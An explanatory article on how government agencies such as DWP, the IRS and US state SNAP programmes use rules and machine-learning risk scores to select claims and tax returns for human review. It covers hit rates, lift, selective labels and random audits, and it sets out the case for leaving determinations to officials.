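# Risk-based selection of government claims and audits with AI, and the case for human decisions

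## What is risk-based triage, and how does it differ from an automated decision?

Risk-based triage means using risk scores to choose which tax returns, benefit claims or payments officials examine, and in what order. A risk score estimates how likely a case is to be wrong or fraudulent, or how much money is at stake. Tax authorities, benefit agencies and public health insurers use such scores. Some come from a few hand-written rules and others from machine learning, in which software derives the scoring formula from the outcomes of past cases.

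Triage ends when the agency refers the selected case to an official for review. The determination, which comes later, is the official finding that settles a person's entitlement, tax, debt or penalty. The determination is automated if a system makes it without a person weighing the case. People often confuse triage with automated determination because the same score can be used for both. An agency could use a high score to move a claim to the top of a caseworker's pile, or to refuse the claim without anyone reviewing it.

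### One claim and one tax return, from filing to outcome

A system can intervene at five points in a case: selection for review, a payment hold, the determination, the recovery of money, and a penalty. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on a low income, provides an example of the first three. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances totalling £0.8bn in 2024-25, and scores the requests with a machine learning model. DWP's December 2025 public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the steps.

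When a request arrives, the model calculates the probability that it is fraudulent. If the probability is high, DWP refers the request to an employee, who reviews the available information. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model produced the referral. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against the employee's bias.

The claimant meanwhile faces a payment hold, which means that the agency delays the money while it checks the case, before anyone has found anything wrong. By DWP's figures, the median delay is one day longer for flagged requests that the employee approves than for requests that DWP approves automatically. The employee then makes the determination by approving or declining the advance. A claimant can appeal against a refusal or ask again, and DWP decides separately whether the person is entitled to Universal Credit.

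Suppose the claim succeeds, and a year later the claimant moves in with a partner and does not report it. DWP may select the case a second time, since its staff also review existing claims they consider at risk of being incorrect. An official asks for evidence, corrects the award and works out how much DWP has overpaid. DWP then recovers the money if it still can. A penalty requires a further finding about the claimant's conduct, because a lie and an honest mistake can produce the same overpayment.

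A tax return passes through the same five points, but it starts with the taxpayer's calculation. For example, an American worker may claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for low earners that can produce a refund. The tax authority can score the return, select it for audit, and hold the refund while it asks for proof of details such as where a child lived during the year. An examiner then accepts the return or changes it, and a change may leave the worker with a smaller refund, a debt or a penalty. If the authority never selects the return, the worker's figure stands.

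### Fraud, error and "improper payment"

A wrong payment need not involve a dishonest recipient. In DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the department's statisticians sort overpayments by cause:

- **Fraud:** the claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and could reasonably be expected to understand the effect on the benefit. There must also be evidence of fraud or a suspicion of fraudulent intent.
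- **Claimant error:** the claimant made the same kind of mistake or omission, but with no evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent.
- **Official error:** a public body failed to act, acted late or assessed the case wrongly, and nobody outside it materially contributed.

The difference between fraud and claimant error therefore depends on the claimant's state of mind, and for statistical purposes a reviewer's suspicion is enough to classify an overpayment as fraud. The fraud total in DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* (2025) also includes overpayments to claimants who did not provide evidence or engage with the review, equal to 0.9% of all Universal Credit spending that year. Some of these claimants may well have committed fraud and stopped responding when they were questioned. But failing to respond is weaker evidence of fraud than a forged payslip,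 and the published figure includes both kinds of case.

One claim can also be wrong in both directions. DWP gives the example of a person who receives £100, with one error that adds £50 and another that leaves out £20. The correct payment is £70, so the net overpayment is £30. A reviewer who looked only for overpayments would have cut the award to £50, which is £20 too little.

The American term "improper payment" is wider still. Federal law applies it to any payment that an agency should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount, underpayments included. Agencies must also add payments whose correctness they cannot establish because documents are missing. GAO's *Improper Payments*, an April 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, breaks down the total for fiscal year 2025:

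| Type of improper payment | Estimated amount |
|---|---|
| Overpayments | $153.1bn |
| Unknown: the agency cannot tell whether the payment was correct | $14.3bn |
| Underpayments | $10.0bn |
| Technically improper: the recipient was entitled to the money, but the agency broke a rule in paying it | $8.4bn |

Even the overpayments in the top row are not necessarily fraudulent. GAO's *Improper Payments and Fraud* (2023) notes that agency officials determine whether a payment was improper, but only a court or another adjudicator can determine that somebody committed fraud. It adds that the procedure for estimating improper payments cannot measure fraud.

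GAO has estimated fraud separately. In *Fraud and Improper Payments*, his testimony to Congress as GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas (2026) put the federal loss at $233bn to $521bn a year, using data for 2018 to 2022. The top of that range is far above the highest annual total of improper payments that agencies have reported, $281bn in 2021. Since every fraudulent payment is also improper, either the upper estimate is too high or agencies' reported totals miss a great deal. Both are probably true to some extent, but we can't tell from these figures alone.

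### The scale of the problem

DWP estimates that it overpaid £9.9bn in 2025-26, or 3.2% of its £308.6bn benefit spending. Its first estimate for 2024-25 was £9.5bn, or 3.3%, and it later restated the amount as £9.4bn. DWP found no statistically significant change in the overall overpayment rate between the two years, so the larger sum mostly reflects higher spending.

The National Audit Office, which audits British central government, splits the £9.9bn into £6.8bn of fraud, £2.0bn of claimant error and £1.1bn of official error in its *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026). Official error also led to £1.2bn of underpayments, so it cost claimants slightly more than it cost the Treasury.

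These totals exclude £1.03bn that DWP overpaid in Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, to people it would not reasonably expect to know they had to report a change. They also exclude money that people missed out on. Andrew Western (2026), a DWP minister, told Parliament that people could have been eligible for £3.7bn more if they had told DWP their correct circumstances.

In the United States, GAO counted about $186bn of improper payments across 64 programmes in fiscal year 2025. That was $24bn more than the year before, largely because some programmes reported estimates they had not reported in 2024. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025* puts spending in the programmes covered at $4.5 trillion, so the overall rate was about 4%. But the estimated rate was 6.1% for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for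 people on low incomes, and 32.7% for the Earned Income Tax Credit. Some large programmes, including the main federal cash grant for poor families, reported no estimate.

### Why agencies select cases at all

DWP pays benefits to 24.3 million people. Its largest review programme, Targeted Case Review, covers only Universal Credit. It had about 5,900 staff in 2025, according to Civil Service World's *DWP reports benefit fraud ‘heading in right direction’*. If those staff had to cover every DWP recipient, each would be responsible for some 4,100 people. Caseloads on that scale are why no agency of this size looks closely at everybody.

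Checking everyone is possible for a narrow class of payments. DWP used to require every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the scoring tool, argues that universal checks would be inefficient and would add steps for every legitimate claimant. The department also rules out doing nothing while fraudsters take money, so it uses scoring as a middle course.

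Random checks are another way to choose which claims to review. They give every claim a known chance of review, and they are the only way to learn how common error is across a whole benefit. DWP bases its national estimates on them. For 2024-25, its staff reviewed a random sample of around 12,900 claims, or 0.05% of the total. But random checking can be a very wasteful way to find errors. Only 2 in 100 State Pension claims in that sample were overpaid, so a reviewer looking for overpayments would have opened about fifty files to find one.

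Agencies can also follow tips from the public and the hunches of their own staff. These draw on knowledge that no database holds, but they can also let a neighbour's grudge or a caseworker's prejudice influence which cases get reviewed. Another option is to match records. Thomas reported that when GAO compared recipients of a federal health insurance tax credit with official death data, it found over 58,000 who were recorded as dead. In about 7,000 instances the recorded death came before enrolment, which is hard to explain innocently unless the record is wrong. In the others, the person may have died while insured. Even a match with death records is therefore a reason to open a file, but doesn't establish wrongdoing.

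Any method of selection produces false positives, which are correct claims or returns that the agency flags as suspect. A method's hit rate is the share of reviewed cases in which officials find an error or fraud. If a model flags 100 requests and officials find 30 of them fraudulent, the hit rate is 30% and the other 70 are false positives. For its advances model, DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee denies payment. This measure is only as accurate as the employee's judgement, because a wrongful refusal counts as a success for the model.

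A hit rate is also hard to interpret without the error rate in a random sample. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims examined under Targeted Case Review in 2024-25 were incorrect, less than DWP had expected. In the same year, 21 in 100 randomly sampled Universal Credit claims were too high. Different teams carry out the two reviews, perhaps to different depths, so the comparison doesn't settle how well the programme works.

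### From ordering the queue to issuing the debt notice

The same score can do very different amounts of work. The ladder below runs from the least automation to the most.

| What the system does | What a person still does | What happens before a person looks |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the queue | Reviews every case, riskiest first | Some people wait longer than others |
| Selects cases for referral | Reviews the selected cases and makes each determination | Nothing, if payment continues |
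| Recommends an outcome | Accepts or rejects the recommendation | Nothing, if payment continues |
| Holds the payment | Reviews the case, then releases or refuses the money | The money is late |
| Makes the determination | Looks only if the person objects | A refusal, a lower benefit or a higher tax bill |
| Issues the debt notice, starts recovery or adds a penalty | Looks only if the person objects | A demand for money |

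A detection-only design stays on the rungs above the payment hold, so a score can trigger a review but cannot itself refuse, stop, reduce or reclaim anything. A recommendation formally meets this condition, but if an official accepts every recommendation, each one is in effect a determination. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against benefit recipients from averaged income data, belongs on the bottom rung. The legal line between a preparatory step and a decision need not match any of these rungs.

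DWP's advances model is hard to classify. It leaves every refusal to an employee who cannot see the score, so it is close to purely detection-only. But a high score also delays payment until that employee has reviewed the case, which on a strict reading is already a payment hold. Any check before payment has the same problem. Agencies still have good reason to check early. GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) cites a British government review in which prevention returned around four times as much as enforcement after the event. The practical questions are how long the hold lasts and what the person lives on meanwhile. A median delay of one extra day is reassuring about the typical case, but it is less reassuring about the slowest cases.

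The ladder does not distinguish automatic approval from automatic refusal. DWP states that there is "no automated decision making by the model", but the same record mentions requests that the department approves automatically. Since an approval that no person has considered is also an automated decision, the two statements are compatible only if the first refers just to the requests that the model flags.

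Automated refusals and automated approvals go wrong in different ways, however. A mistaken refusal immediately harms someone who was entitled to the money and must now challenge the decision. Mistaken approvals cost the public money at first, and the recipient may have to repay it months later. They are also harder to notice, because few people complain about a mistake in their favour, so the agency needs random checks to find out how often they happen. An agency can accept that risk and automate approvals while leaving every refusal to an official. Tax authorities do something similar when they accept a return as filed, and hardly anyone thinks of that as a machine deciding a person's tax.

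## How does a risk score turn claims and tax returns into a review queue?

Agencies build risk scores in several ways and often combine them. The methods differ mainly in what an agency needs before it can start. An experienced caseworker may be enough to write a rule, while training a machine learning model may take thousands of old cases with known outcomes.

### Rules, matches, patterns and links

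The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as referring every claim in which the stated rent exceeds the stated income. Officials can easily explain such a referral. But the rule catches only what its author thought of, and a claimant who learns that staff check rents above £1,000 can claim £990. An agency with many rules can assign points to each one and add up the points for the rules a claim meets, which produces a crude risk score.

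Data matching compares a claim with a second set of records, as GAO did when it looked for dead people among the recipients of a health insurance tax credit. Nevada is introducing such a check for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). In a press release from SAS (2026), a software company that works for the state, a Nevada official describes a system that continuously checks household income and alerts staff when it exceeds the program's limit. Matching fails when two people share a name and birth date, or when one database is out of date. It also can't detect what was never recorded, such as cash wages.

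A supervised classifier uses past reviews to find the combination of facts that best separates cases where reviewers found a problem from those where they didn't. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances works this way. The method can find combinations that no rule-writer would think of, but it also repeats earlier reviewers' oversights.

Anomaly detection needs no past outcomes. The software works out how the entries on a return usually relate to each other, then gives a high score to returns that depart from the pattern. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used one such tool, the Line Anomaly Recommender, since March 2021 for corporations with assets between $10m and $250m. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the tool. It gives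 a risk score to each line of the return and to the return as a whole. IRS employees then assess the results and offer the high-risk returns to auditors. An unusual return may be correct, for example if the company has strange ratios because it has just lost its largest customer. The software can also miss a form of cheating that half an industry practises, because it will look normal.

Network analysis examines the links between cases. The software treats each claimant, address, phone number and bank account as a point and joins the points that appear together. Forty claims that look ordinary individually may all be paid into the same account. That could mean organised fraud, or a charity that manages money for homeless people, and an official has to find out which. In tax, the method suits large partnerships because their partners are often other partnerships. TIGTA notes that the IRS struggles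 to trace transactions through these tiers to the partner whose tax is in question.

### Software that reads the documents

All these methods work on entries in a database, such as an income figure or the number of children. But much of a benefit case consists of payslips, leases, letters and caseworkers' notes. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can extract facts from these documents and compare them with the application form.

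American states have a new reason to buy tools that catch errors in SNAP. The federal government now pays the full cost of SNAP benefits, but a July 2025 law will make states with high error rates pay a share from October 2027. According to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026), the share will be 5% for an error rate between 6% and 8%, 10% for a rate between 8% and 10%, and 15% above that. In fiscal year 2025, the national rate was 10.6% and only nine states were below 6%. The rate includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and both are usually unintentional, according to experts quoted in CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*.

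Many of the mistakes are in the paperwork. *SNAP Payment Error Rate*, a page by Michigan's health and human services department (MDHHS), lists wrongly budgeted income, gaps in verification and data entry errors among the main causes. Suppose an applicant uploads a payslip for $400 and writes on the form that she earns about $870 a month. Her monthly figure is right if the payslip covers two weeks. If it covers one week, she earns about $1,730 a month, and an award based on her figure will be too high. Software that reads the pay period and finds the mismatch can flag it for a caseworker to check before the first payment. *Human in the loop AI for SNAP accuracy*, a page by Maximus, a contractor that sells such software, gives a similar example of wage stubs that don't match what an applicant reported.

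Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with rule-based indicators to find inconsistencies before staff approve a case, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. A department spokeswoman told the Michigan Advance that the state had used character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text, for several years and had recently added "AI-assisted case reading" (*Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, republished in the Daily Press, 2026). It is unclear from that description how much of the reading a language model does. The department says that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision.

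Blake said MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. News reports differ on how many of those reviews the $150,000 covers, so dividing one number by the other could be misleading. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case that has no error, so nobody outside the department can work out its hit rate. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch wants to know about mistakes on complicated applications and those from second-language speakers, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Both are sensible to check because an unusual household or an awkward phrase can easily look like an inconsistency.

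Nevada has bought something closer to a conventional risk score. SAS software scores the state's SNAP determinations every month by how likely they are to be wrong and how much money is at stake, and caseworkers use the scores to decide what to review first. SAS says caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months' results. That looks encouraging given that the state spent about $1m on the system, but it is weak evidence of how well the score sorts cases unless we also know how many cases staff reviewed and what they would have found in a random selection. SAS also expects the model to get better at telling honest mistakes from fraud as it processes more data, and it may, but case records seldom show what a claimant intended.

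Other tools answer caseworkers' questions instead of selecting cases. Government Executive (2026) describes a SNAP pilot in which a caseworker types a question about policy, such as how a change in income affects benefits, and gets a plain-language answer with cited sources. The caseworker still decides eligibility. Language models can hallucinate, or produce fluent but false statements, and advocates in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) said they saw little evidence of safeguards. A false statement is fairly easy to catch when the software points to two figures on two pages, but much harder when it wrongly reports that the documents agree, because then nobody has a reason to open them.

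### Building a supervised model, step by step

Building a supervised classifier starts with choosing the label, the outcome the model should predict. DWP takes the label for its advances model from the outcomes of past requests. Such a label records what an official concluded, and officials miss things. In a 2024 report on unpaid tax, GAO found that adjusting for what IRS auditors fail to detect raises the estimate of underreporting by individuals from $145bn to $278bn. Many returns that auditors passed as correct must have been wrong, and a model trained on them will score some undetected evasion as compliance.

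The choice of label also determines which mistakes the agency looks for. A state that wants to lower its SNAP error rate might train a model on payment errors. But a finance expert whom Blake quotes points out that the main rate excludes eligible people the state wrongly turned away. A model trained on payment errors would not help caseworkers find them.

Next the agency chooses the features, which are the facts the model may use. DWP's features are characteristics of the claim that the software can read at the time of the request. The timing matters because a model trained on a field that staff fill in only after they become suspicious will do very well on old cases but be useless on new ones, where the field is still empty.

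Training fits a formula to the old cases. In the simplest type of model, each feature has a weight and the score is the weighted sum. The software adjusts the weights until high scores go mostly to cases with a bad label. A random forest, a more flexible type, averages the answers of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Developers hold back some of the old cases and test the finished formula on them, because a model can fit its training cases closely by picking up chance patterns in the data. DWP has withheld its model's design and the size of its training data, saying that disclosure would help fraudsters or hamper enforcement.

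The model's output may look like a probability without being one. Calibration means adjusting the scores so that, for example, about 30 of every 100 cases with a score of 30% turn out to be wrong. Scores are often miscalibrated because developers, to give the model enough examples of fraud, train it on a file where fraud is much more common than in reality, for example 50% of cases instead of 3%. The resulting scores are far too high but may still put the cases in the right order. That is enough if an agency only wants a ranking, but it needs calibrated scores if it wants to multiply the probability by an amount of money.

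The agency then sets a threshold, the score above which it flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong claims but also flags more correct ones. In practice, the number of staff often determines the threshold. An agency that can review 500 cases a week takes the 500 with the highest scores, and the lowest of those scores becomes the threshold. The model is useless without staff to review the cases it flags. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO's audit of AI at the IRS, reports that an official said the agency might not deploy a model for prioritising returns because it might no longer have the staff to audit them.

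Finally, the agency refers the flagged cases to officials, whose findings can become labels for the next version of the model. DWP retrains its advances model when performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment shows statistical disparities between groups.

### How many flags are right

Three numbers determine a model's hit rate. The base rate is the share of all claims that are wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong claims that the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags. Then:

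hit rate = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In a hypothetical batch of 100,000 claims, 3% are wrong. A model with a detection rate of 60% flags 1,800 of the 3,000 wrong claims. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 4,850 of the 97,000 correct ones. Reviewers therefore receive 6,650 cases, and the hit rate, or share that contain an error, is 27%. Random selection would have a hit rate of 3%, so the lift, which is the model's hit rate divided by the random one, is 9.

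A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, yet almost three quarters of the people this model flags have done nothing wrong. There are simply far more correct claims than wrong ones, so 5% of the correct claims outnumbers 60% of the wrong ones. The problem gets worse as errors become rarer:

| | 3% of claims wrong | 0.5% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 3,000 | 500 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 1,800 | 300 |
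| Correct claims flagged | 4,850 | 4,975 |
| Total flagged | 6,650 | 5,275 |
| Hit rate | 27% | 5.7% |
| Lift | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| Wrong claims missed | 1,200 | 200 |

With a base rate of 0.5%, about 94 of every 100 flags are false. The lift still goes up, and as errors become even rarer it approaches 12, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a higher lift for a model that is wrong about nearly everyone it flags. A score that finds mistakes fairly well may also find fraud badly, because deliberate fraud is only a part of all error and so has a lower base rate.

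Suppose the base rate is 3% again, but staff can review only 2,000 of the 6,650 flagged claims. If they pick 2,000 at random, they can expect to find about 540 wrong claims, because the hit rate is still 27%. They will do better if they start with the highest scores and the scores rank the flagged claims well. Suppose half of the top 2,000 are wrong. Staff then find 1,000 wrong claims, a hit rate of 50%, but miss the other 2,000 of the 3,000 wrong claims. A random 2,000 from all the claims would have contained about 60 wrong ones. The formula gives only the average hit rate across all flagged claims. To calculate the hit rate for the top 2,000, the agency needs the detection and false-positive rates at the higher threshold that flags only those claims.

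### Which case comes first

So far the queue runs from the most probable error to the least. An agency can instead rank cases by the money it expects to recover after paying for the review:

expected net recovery = probability of error × amount recoverable − cost of review

Two invented cases swap places depending on the choice.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 80% | 20% |
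| Amount recoverable if wrong | £200 | £3,000 |
| Cost of review | £60 | £150 |
| Expected net recovery | £100 | £450 |

Case A ranks first by probability, and case B ranks first by money. An agency that fills its queue with cases like B will recover more, but four out of five reviews will disturb someone who made no mistake. The IRS faced this trade-off when it piloted a new model for selecting individual returns. TIGTA reports that the model would bring in more tax per audit hour but also increase the share of audits that lead to no change in the return. At the time of the 2025 report, IRS management had not decided whether to use the model.

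Ranking by money requires more accurate probabilities from the model. If the true probability for case B is 4% rather than 20%, the expected recovery falls to £120 and the review loses £30. The amount must also be realistic, since an agency may never recover a £3,000 overpayment from someone with no savings. Even a correct ranking by recovery puts underpayments at the bottom of the list, because finding one costs the agency money. SNAP agencies can't ignore underpayments, because they count towards the federal error rate. The choice of ranking also affects which groups an agency audits.

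### How the IRS scores returns

The IRS has scored returns by computer for decades using the discriminant function, or DIF. A higher score means that a return has more potential for an audit. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) explains that the score uses a modified form of linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical technique. It finds the weighted sum of features that best separates two groups, in this case returns that need a significant adjustment and returns that don't. The IRS also considers other measures and policy objectives, so a high score doesn't guarantee an audit.

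The training data is unusual because it comes from audits of randomly selected returns. Each year the National Research Program selects about 15,000 returns, though the number has been falling. The IRS groups taxpayers by income and the credits they claim, then draws returns at random from each group. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit concentrates on a few issues. The IRS uses only these audits to train the DIF score and estimate the tax gap, so the score reflects a cross-section of all taxpayers. However, thousands of people, many of them fully compliant, go through a demanding audit because they were selected at random.

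The newer AI tools mostly do without audit results. TIGTA examined four models for choosing returns or issues, and the IRS classes all of them as unsupervised, meaning that they learn from current returns with no labels attached:

- A classification model for individual returns recommends the three issues on a return that most deserve examination, and the auditor can add or remove issues. It replaced a manual process. The IRS moved 14 employees from that work to audits and estimates that they could bring in about $26.1m more in assessments a year.
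- A selection model for individual returns is the one whose pilot produced more money per hour and more fruitless audits.
- The Line Anomaly Recommender covers mid-sized corporations.
- The Large Partnership Compliance model looks for risks in some of the largest partnership returns. By April 2024 the IRS had selected 82 returns from tax year 2021 that the model had rated high risk, but it had not finished those audits when TIGTA reported.

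Little is known about how well these tools work. The IRS tested them before deployment, either in pilots with random samples or against historical audits, but it has no adequate process for checking whether they now do better than the methods they replaced. TIGTA found no specific audit results for the corporate tool.

There are many more tools than these four. GAO counted 126 active AI projects at the IRS in June 2025. Of these, 43 were for tax compliance and fraud detection, and 18 of the 43 were in operation. Most of the compliance tools give an official a score or a recommendation, and the official decides whether to open an audit or investigation. GAO found two exceptions. One determines whether taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had earlier flagged for identity theft get relief. The other pauses a refund when the return looks like possible identity theft, and an employee then decides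 whether to release the money. Because the second tool holds a payment before any person reviews the case, it falls outside a strict detection-only design.

### The cases nobody checks

An agency learns whether a claim was wrong only if somebody examines it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it gets worse when the cases a model selects are later used to train that model.

Suppose a benefit agency's past reviews came mostly from tips about undeclared partners. A model trained on those reviews gives high scores to claimants who seem to have a partner. Reviewers check these claimants and find plenty of errors, so the next training file contains even more cases of undeclared partners. Meanwhile, some claimants are hiding savings, and nobody reviews them. If the agency leaves unreviewed claims out of the training file, the file has no evidence about hidden savings. It is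 worse to count unreviewed claims as correct, because the model will then treat signs of hidden savings as signs of honesty. The hit rate may still rise throughout, and managers may conclude that the model is improving.

Feeding results back into the model is therefore useful but not enough. TIGTA recommends that the IRS do more of it. Among other things, the agency could look at productive issues that auditors added themselves and the model had not suggested. This would show what the model misses on audited returns, but not what it misses on returns that nobody selected. Many agencies do even less with their results. Half of the 24 federal agencies that GAO surveyed in 2023 did not regularly change their fraud controls in response to evaluations.

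Random audits fix the problem because they also reach claims with low scores. Suppose an agency reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring claims out of 100,000, plus a random 990 of the other 99,000, and finds 10 errors in the random sample. Each sampled claim represents 100 low-scoring claims, so the agency can estimate that its model missed about 1,000 errors. It can also add the 10 cases to the next training file, which may help the model detect kinds of errors it has been missing. The estimate is rough, since a random sample of this size could easily have contained 6 errors or 15. A larger sample would narrow the range, but it would also mean reviewing more people whose claims are fine.

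SNAP already has a source of such cases. Federal rules require each state to review a random sample every month, and MDHHS's *Food Assistance Program Quality Control Reviews* explains that these reviews also check whether the state was right to deny or end benefits. Without the sample, a state could not tell whether a product like SAS's had reduced its error rate, though SAS makes a fair complaint in its marketing that small samples estimate the error rate and do little to reduce it.

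### Recovering money and learning from the same audits

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both find tax adjustments and estimate the average adjustment across all returns, which the IRS needs for the tax gap. They simulated yearly audit selection using the random research audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they knew the result of every return. Each year, a selection method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to "audit". It received the results a year later, retrained a random forest on them and chose again. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times on different subsets of the data, and compared the methods by the total adjustments they found and how closely they could estimate the average.

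A "greedy" method always picks the returns with the highest predicted adjustment. The team's method, adaptive bin sampling, instead sorts the returns into bins by predicted risk and draws a bin at random, with better odds for riskier bins. It then picks a return at random from that bin, with each return equally likely. Every return therefore has a known chance of selection, so the researchers can weight each result by the inverse of that chance, just as each low-scoring claim in the example above stood for 100. They can also shift the odds towards risky bins to recover more, or make the odds more even to get a steadier estimate.

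| Method | Adjustments found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Adaptive bins, set for recovery | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive bin sampling found nearly as much money as the greedy method, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Adaptive bin sampling's estimates were right on average, whereas the greedy method's were off by 16%.

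But the estimates from adaptive bins also varied from run to run, with a spread of 25% or 31%, so a single estimate may well be further from the truth than the greedy one. The new method's advantage is that its errors tend to cancel out over repeated estimates, while the greedy method's error persists and the agency would not know its size. Henderson and colleagues consider an estimate with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes, and the IRS also regards unbiasedness as a priority. An agency that only wanted a rough figure for this year might reasonably disagree. A cheap compromise is to keep the greedy method but choose about 10% of audits at random, which cut the bias to 6%.

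The greedy method's success at finding money suggests that selective labels don't always ruin a model. Henderson and colleagues suggest that its predictions were noisy enough to make it audit a varied mix of returns by accident, but they warn that this variety may not be enough in a larger population. The method also benefited from random audits, which filled the first two years of the simulation. The simulation left out the cost of audits and counted adjustments rather than money collected. Still, the result suggests that an agency that selects audits purely by score may lose track of how much error exists some time before its recoveries fall.

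GAO reported in 2024 that the IRS was piloting AI to choose returns for its research audits and had not finished documenting how the models work. Staff cuts may matter more than how returns are chosen. IRS officials told GAO that fewer auditors will mean fewer audits and so less data on outcomes, perhaps too little to retrain the models reliably when a new tax law changes how people behave.

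## Does scoring find more errors than random checks, and what does it save?

DWP's model for Universal Credit advances can be compared with random checks because staff review some requests at random alongside those with high scores. By DWP's figures, the model finds fraud about three times as efficiently as the random reviews. However, it has saved very little money.

### What the advances model has caught

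An advance is a loan that claimants repay from later Universal Credit payments. They can borrow no more than their first estimated payment. About 80% of advances in 2024-25 went to new claimants, and the rest to people moving from another benefit.

Over three years, DWP staff rejected around 7,000 requests for advances that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5m, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The National Audit Office puts the saving at £4.4m since May 2022. By comparison, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8bn in 2024-25 alone. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) calculates that the yearly rejections amount to less than 0.2% of advances.

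The savings come to about £630 per rejected request, close to the average advance of about £570, so DWP seems to be counting the money it didn't lend. That may overstate the saving, because a rejected claimant can ask again and get the money, and an honest claimant would have repaid it anyway. It may also understate it if a rejection leads staff to discover that the whole Universal Credit claim is false.

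Nobody outside DWP knows whether the model saves more than it costs. The department did not answer when Trendall's sister publication asked. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the publication that such small gains raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

The best argument for the model is that it helps save staff time, which the £4.4m leaves out. DWP says the model and other data-driven checks allowed it to stop requiring an appointment before every advance. If each of 1.4 million appointments took ten minutes of staff time, ending them would free more than 230,000 hours a year. But the other checks account for some of that saving, and DWP has not published an estimate of the time saved.

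### How DWP arrives at "2.9 times"

DWP calculates the ratio by comparing how often staff refuse requests as fraudulent in two groups. The first group consists of requests with high scores. The second is a control sample that combines random samples of low-scoring and high-scoring requests "in equal proportions". Staff don't know which requests the model flagged, so they should review both groups in the same way. The refusal rate in the first group is 2.9 times the rate in the control sample.

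The phrase "in equal proportions" is confusing. It could mean that half of the control sample has high scores and half has low scores. Let H be the refusal rate for high-scoring requests and L the rate for low-scoring ones. The control sample's refusal rate would then be (H + L)/2, and

ratio = H / ((H + L)/2) = 2H / (H + L)

This ratio can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if staff refuse none of the low-scoring requests. An unweighted half-and-half sample could not produce a ratio of 2.9 except through sampling error.

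DWP may instead have sampled the same fraction of each group, such as one request in a hundred. The control sample would then resemble all requests, most of which presumably have low scores. Or DWP may have drawn equal numbers from the two groups and weighted the results by each group's true size. If the model flagged 10% of requests, and staff refused 10% of the flagged requests and 2.7% of the others, the unweighted half-and-half sample would have a refusal rate of 6.35% and the ratio would be 1.6. Under either of the other two methods, the rate would be 3.4% and the ratio 2.9.

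If DWP used either of these methods, 2.9 is the model's lift. DWP later called the control group a "stratified random sample", meaning one drawn separately from each group, which is consistent with both methods. But it has not published the sampling fractions, any weights, the sample size or a margin of error.

The refusal rates are also missing, so a lift of 2.9 could mean 29% against 10% or 2.9% against 1%. The published totals narrow this down a little. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between £0 and £60m in 2024-25, or at most 7.5% of the money paid. The table shows the results for three possible fraud rates, assuming that the true lift is 2.9, the model scores 1.4 million requests a year, and staff reject 2,300 of them after a flag.

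| | 0.5% of requests fraudulent | 2% fraudulent | 7.5% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1.5% | 5.8% | 22% |
| Requests flagged per year | 159,000 | 40,000 | 11,000 |
| Saving per review | £9 | £37 | £137 |
| Share of fraudulent requests caught | 33% | 8% | 2% |

These figures are rough, partly because the £60m limit covers advances that DWP paid and so leaves out fraud that it stopped. They still show that if fraud is rare, nearly all the people the model flags are honest and each review saves less than an hour's work costs. The reviews are worthwhile if fraud is common, but the model then misses almost all of it. Other checks may catch some of what it misses.

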